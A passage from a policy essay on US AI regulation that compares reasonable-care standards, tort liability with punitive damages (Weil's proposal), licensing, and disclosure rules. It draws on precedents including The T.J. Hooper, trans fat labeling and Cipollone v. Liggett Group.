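But someone must decide what is reasonable. Reuters could not immediately establish what the senators meant by "reasonable", according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese retelling of its story. Courts would probably start with what other developers do, and published safety frameworks would be useful evidence, but courts could require more than common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have warned of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. The judge wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt new devices.

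The Senate AI bill is unlikely to become law, since President Trump has said that existing powers are enough, which suggests that he would not sign it. The bill would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so states could lose the reporting duties they have just created.

#### Liability and licensing

Another approach is to make lawsuits easier. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers. Liability encourages a company to use its own knowledge of the risks, so officials don't have to choose the safeguards. Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a bankrupt company cannot pay damages.

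The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) offers a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had also risked a much larger one. The imaginary developer worth $1.75 trillion has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, so its shareholders can ignore $8.25 billion of the public's expected loss of $10 billion a year. If the same kind of carelessness caused five smaller accidents a year, an extra $1.65 billion in damages for each would make up the difference. The sum depends on a probability that no court could measure well, and a developer whose first accident was the catastrophe would not have paid any of these damages beforehand.

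Licensing would let officials intervene before an accident happens. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful AI models in 2023. Officials would need to be able to test each model before approving it, and a slow or expensive process would favor companies that already have money and lawyers.

### What a regulator has to know

Opponents of substantive rules argue that officials know too little to write them. This objection is stronger for AI than for credit cards, because a safety test that is demanding this year may be trivial next year. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers defend SB 53 partly for this reason.

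Companies can also shape rules in their favor. CSIS found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed by June 2026, while those that resembled existing industry practice had become law. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised Californian legislators, told Congress that lobbyists ask for each "shall" to be changed to "may", according to San Francisco Public Press. Disclosure rules face the same pressure, and California's legislature weakened both AB 2013 and SB 53. But a weak conduct rule at least leaves less doubt than a weak disclosure rule about what a company is allowed to do.

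Substantive rules also need disclosure. Banks had to report account data to a federal regulator, which allowed Agarwal and colleagues to show that the fee limits worked. Without those records, card companies could have claimed that the limits were cutting off credit, and nobody could have checked.

### When disclosure leads to stronger rules

Trans fat labeling shows how a disclosure rule can make a later ban easier. The FDA required labels to list trans fat content from 2006, and many manufacturers changed their recipes. The agency estimated that Americans' consumption fell by about 78 percent between 2003 and 2012. By 2015, officials knew that most of the industry could manage without the main source of artificial trans fat. The FDA decided that year that it was no longer generally recognized as safe and gave manufacturers three years to remove it.

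In 1965 Congress required a warning on every cigarette packet and barred states from requiring any other health statement there. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a later version of the law blocked some claims by smokers that cigarette manufacturers' advertising should have warned them more clearly. Smokers could still sue for fraud, but the required warning had replaced part of the duty to warn that it was supposed to support.

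In the first case, an agency had the data and the power to act on them. In the second, compliance with a disclosure rule limited what states and injured people could do. An AI reporting law is more likely to resemble the first if officials receive comparable, unredacted results, have the authority to set standards, and face a deadline for considering whether to set them. It will resemble the second if publishing a framework becomes a defense in court, or if a federal reporting duty overrides stronger state rules.

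Illinois lawmakers anticipated the last danger. Starting in 2029, the state agency must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the Act. Under the amended Senate text, a developer may comply with a federal standard instead of the state's only if the federal standard also requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.
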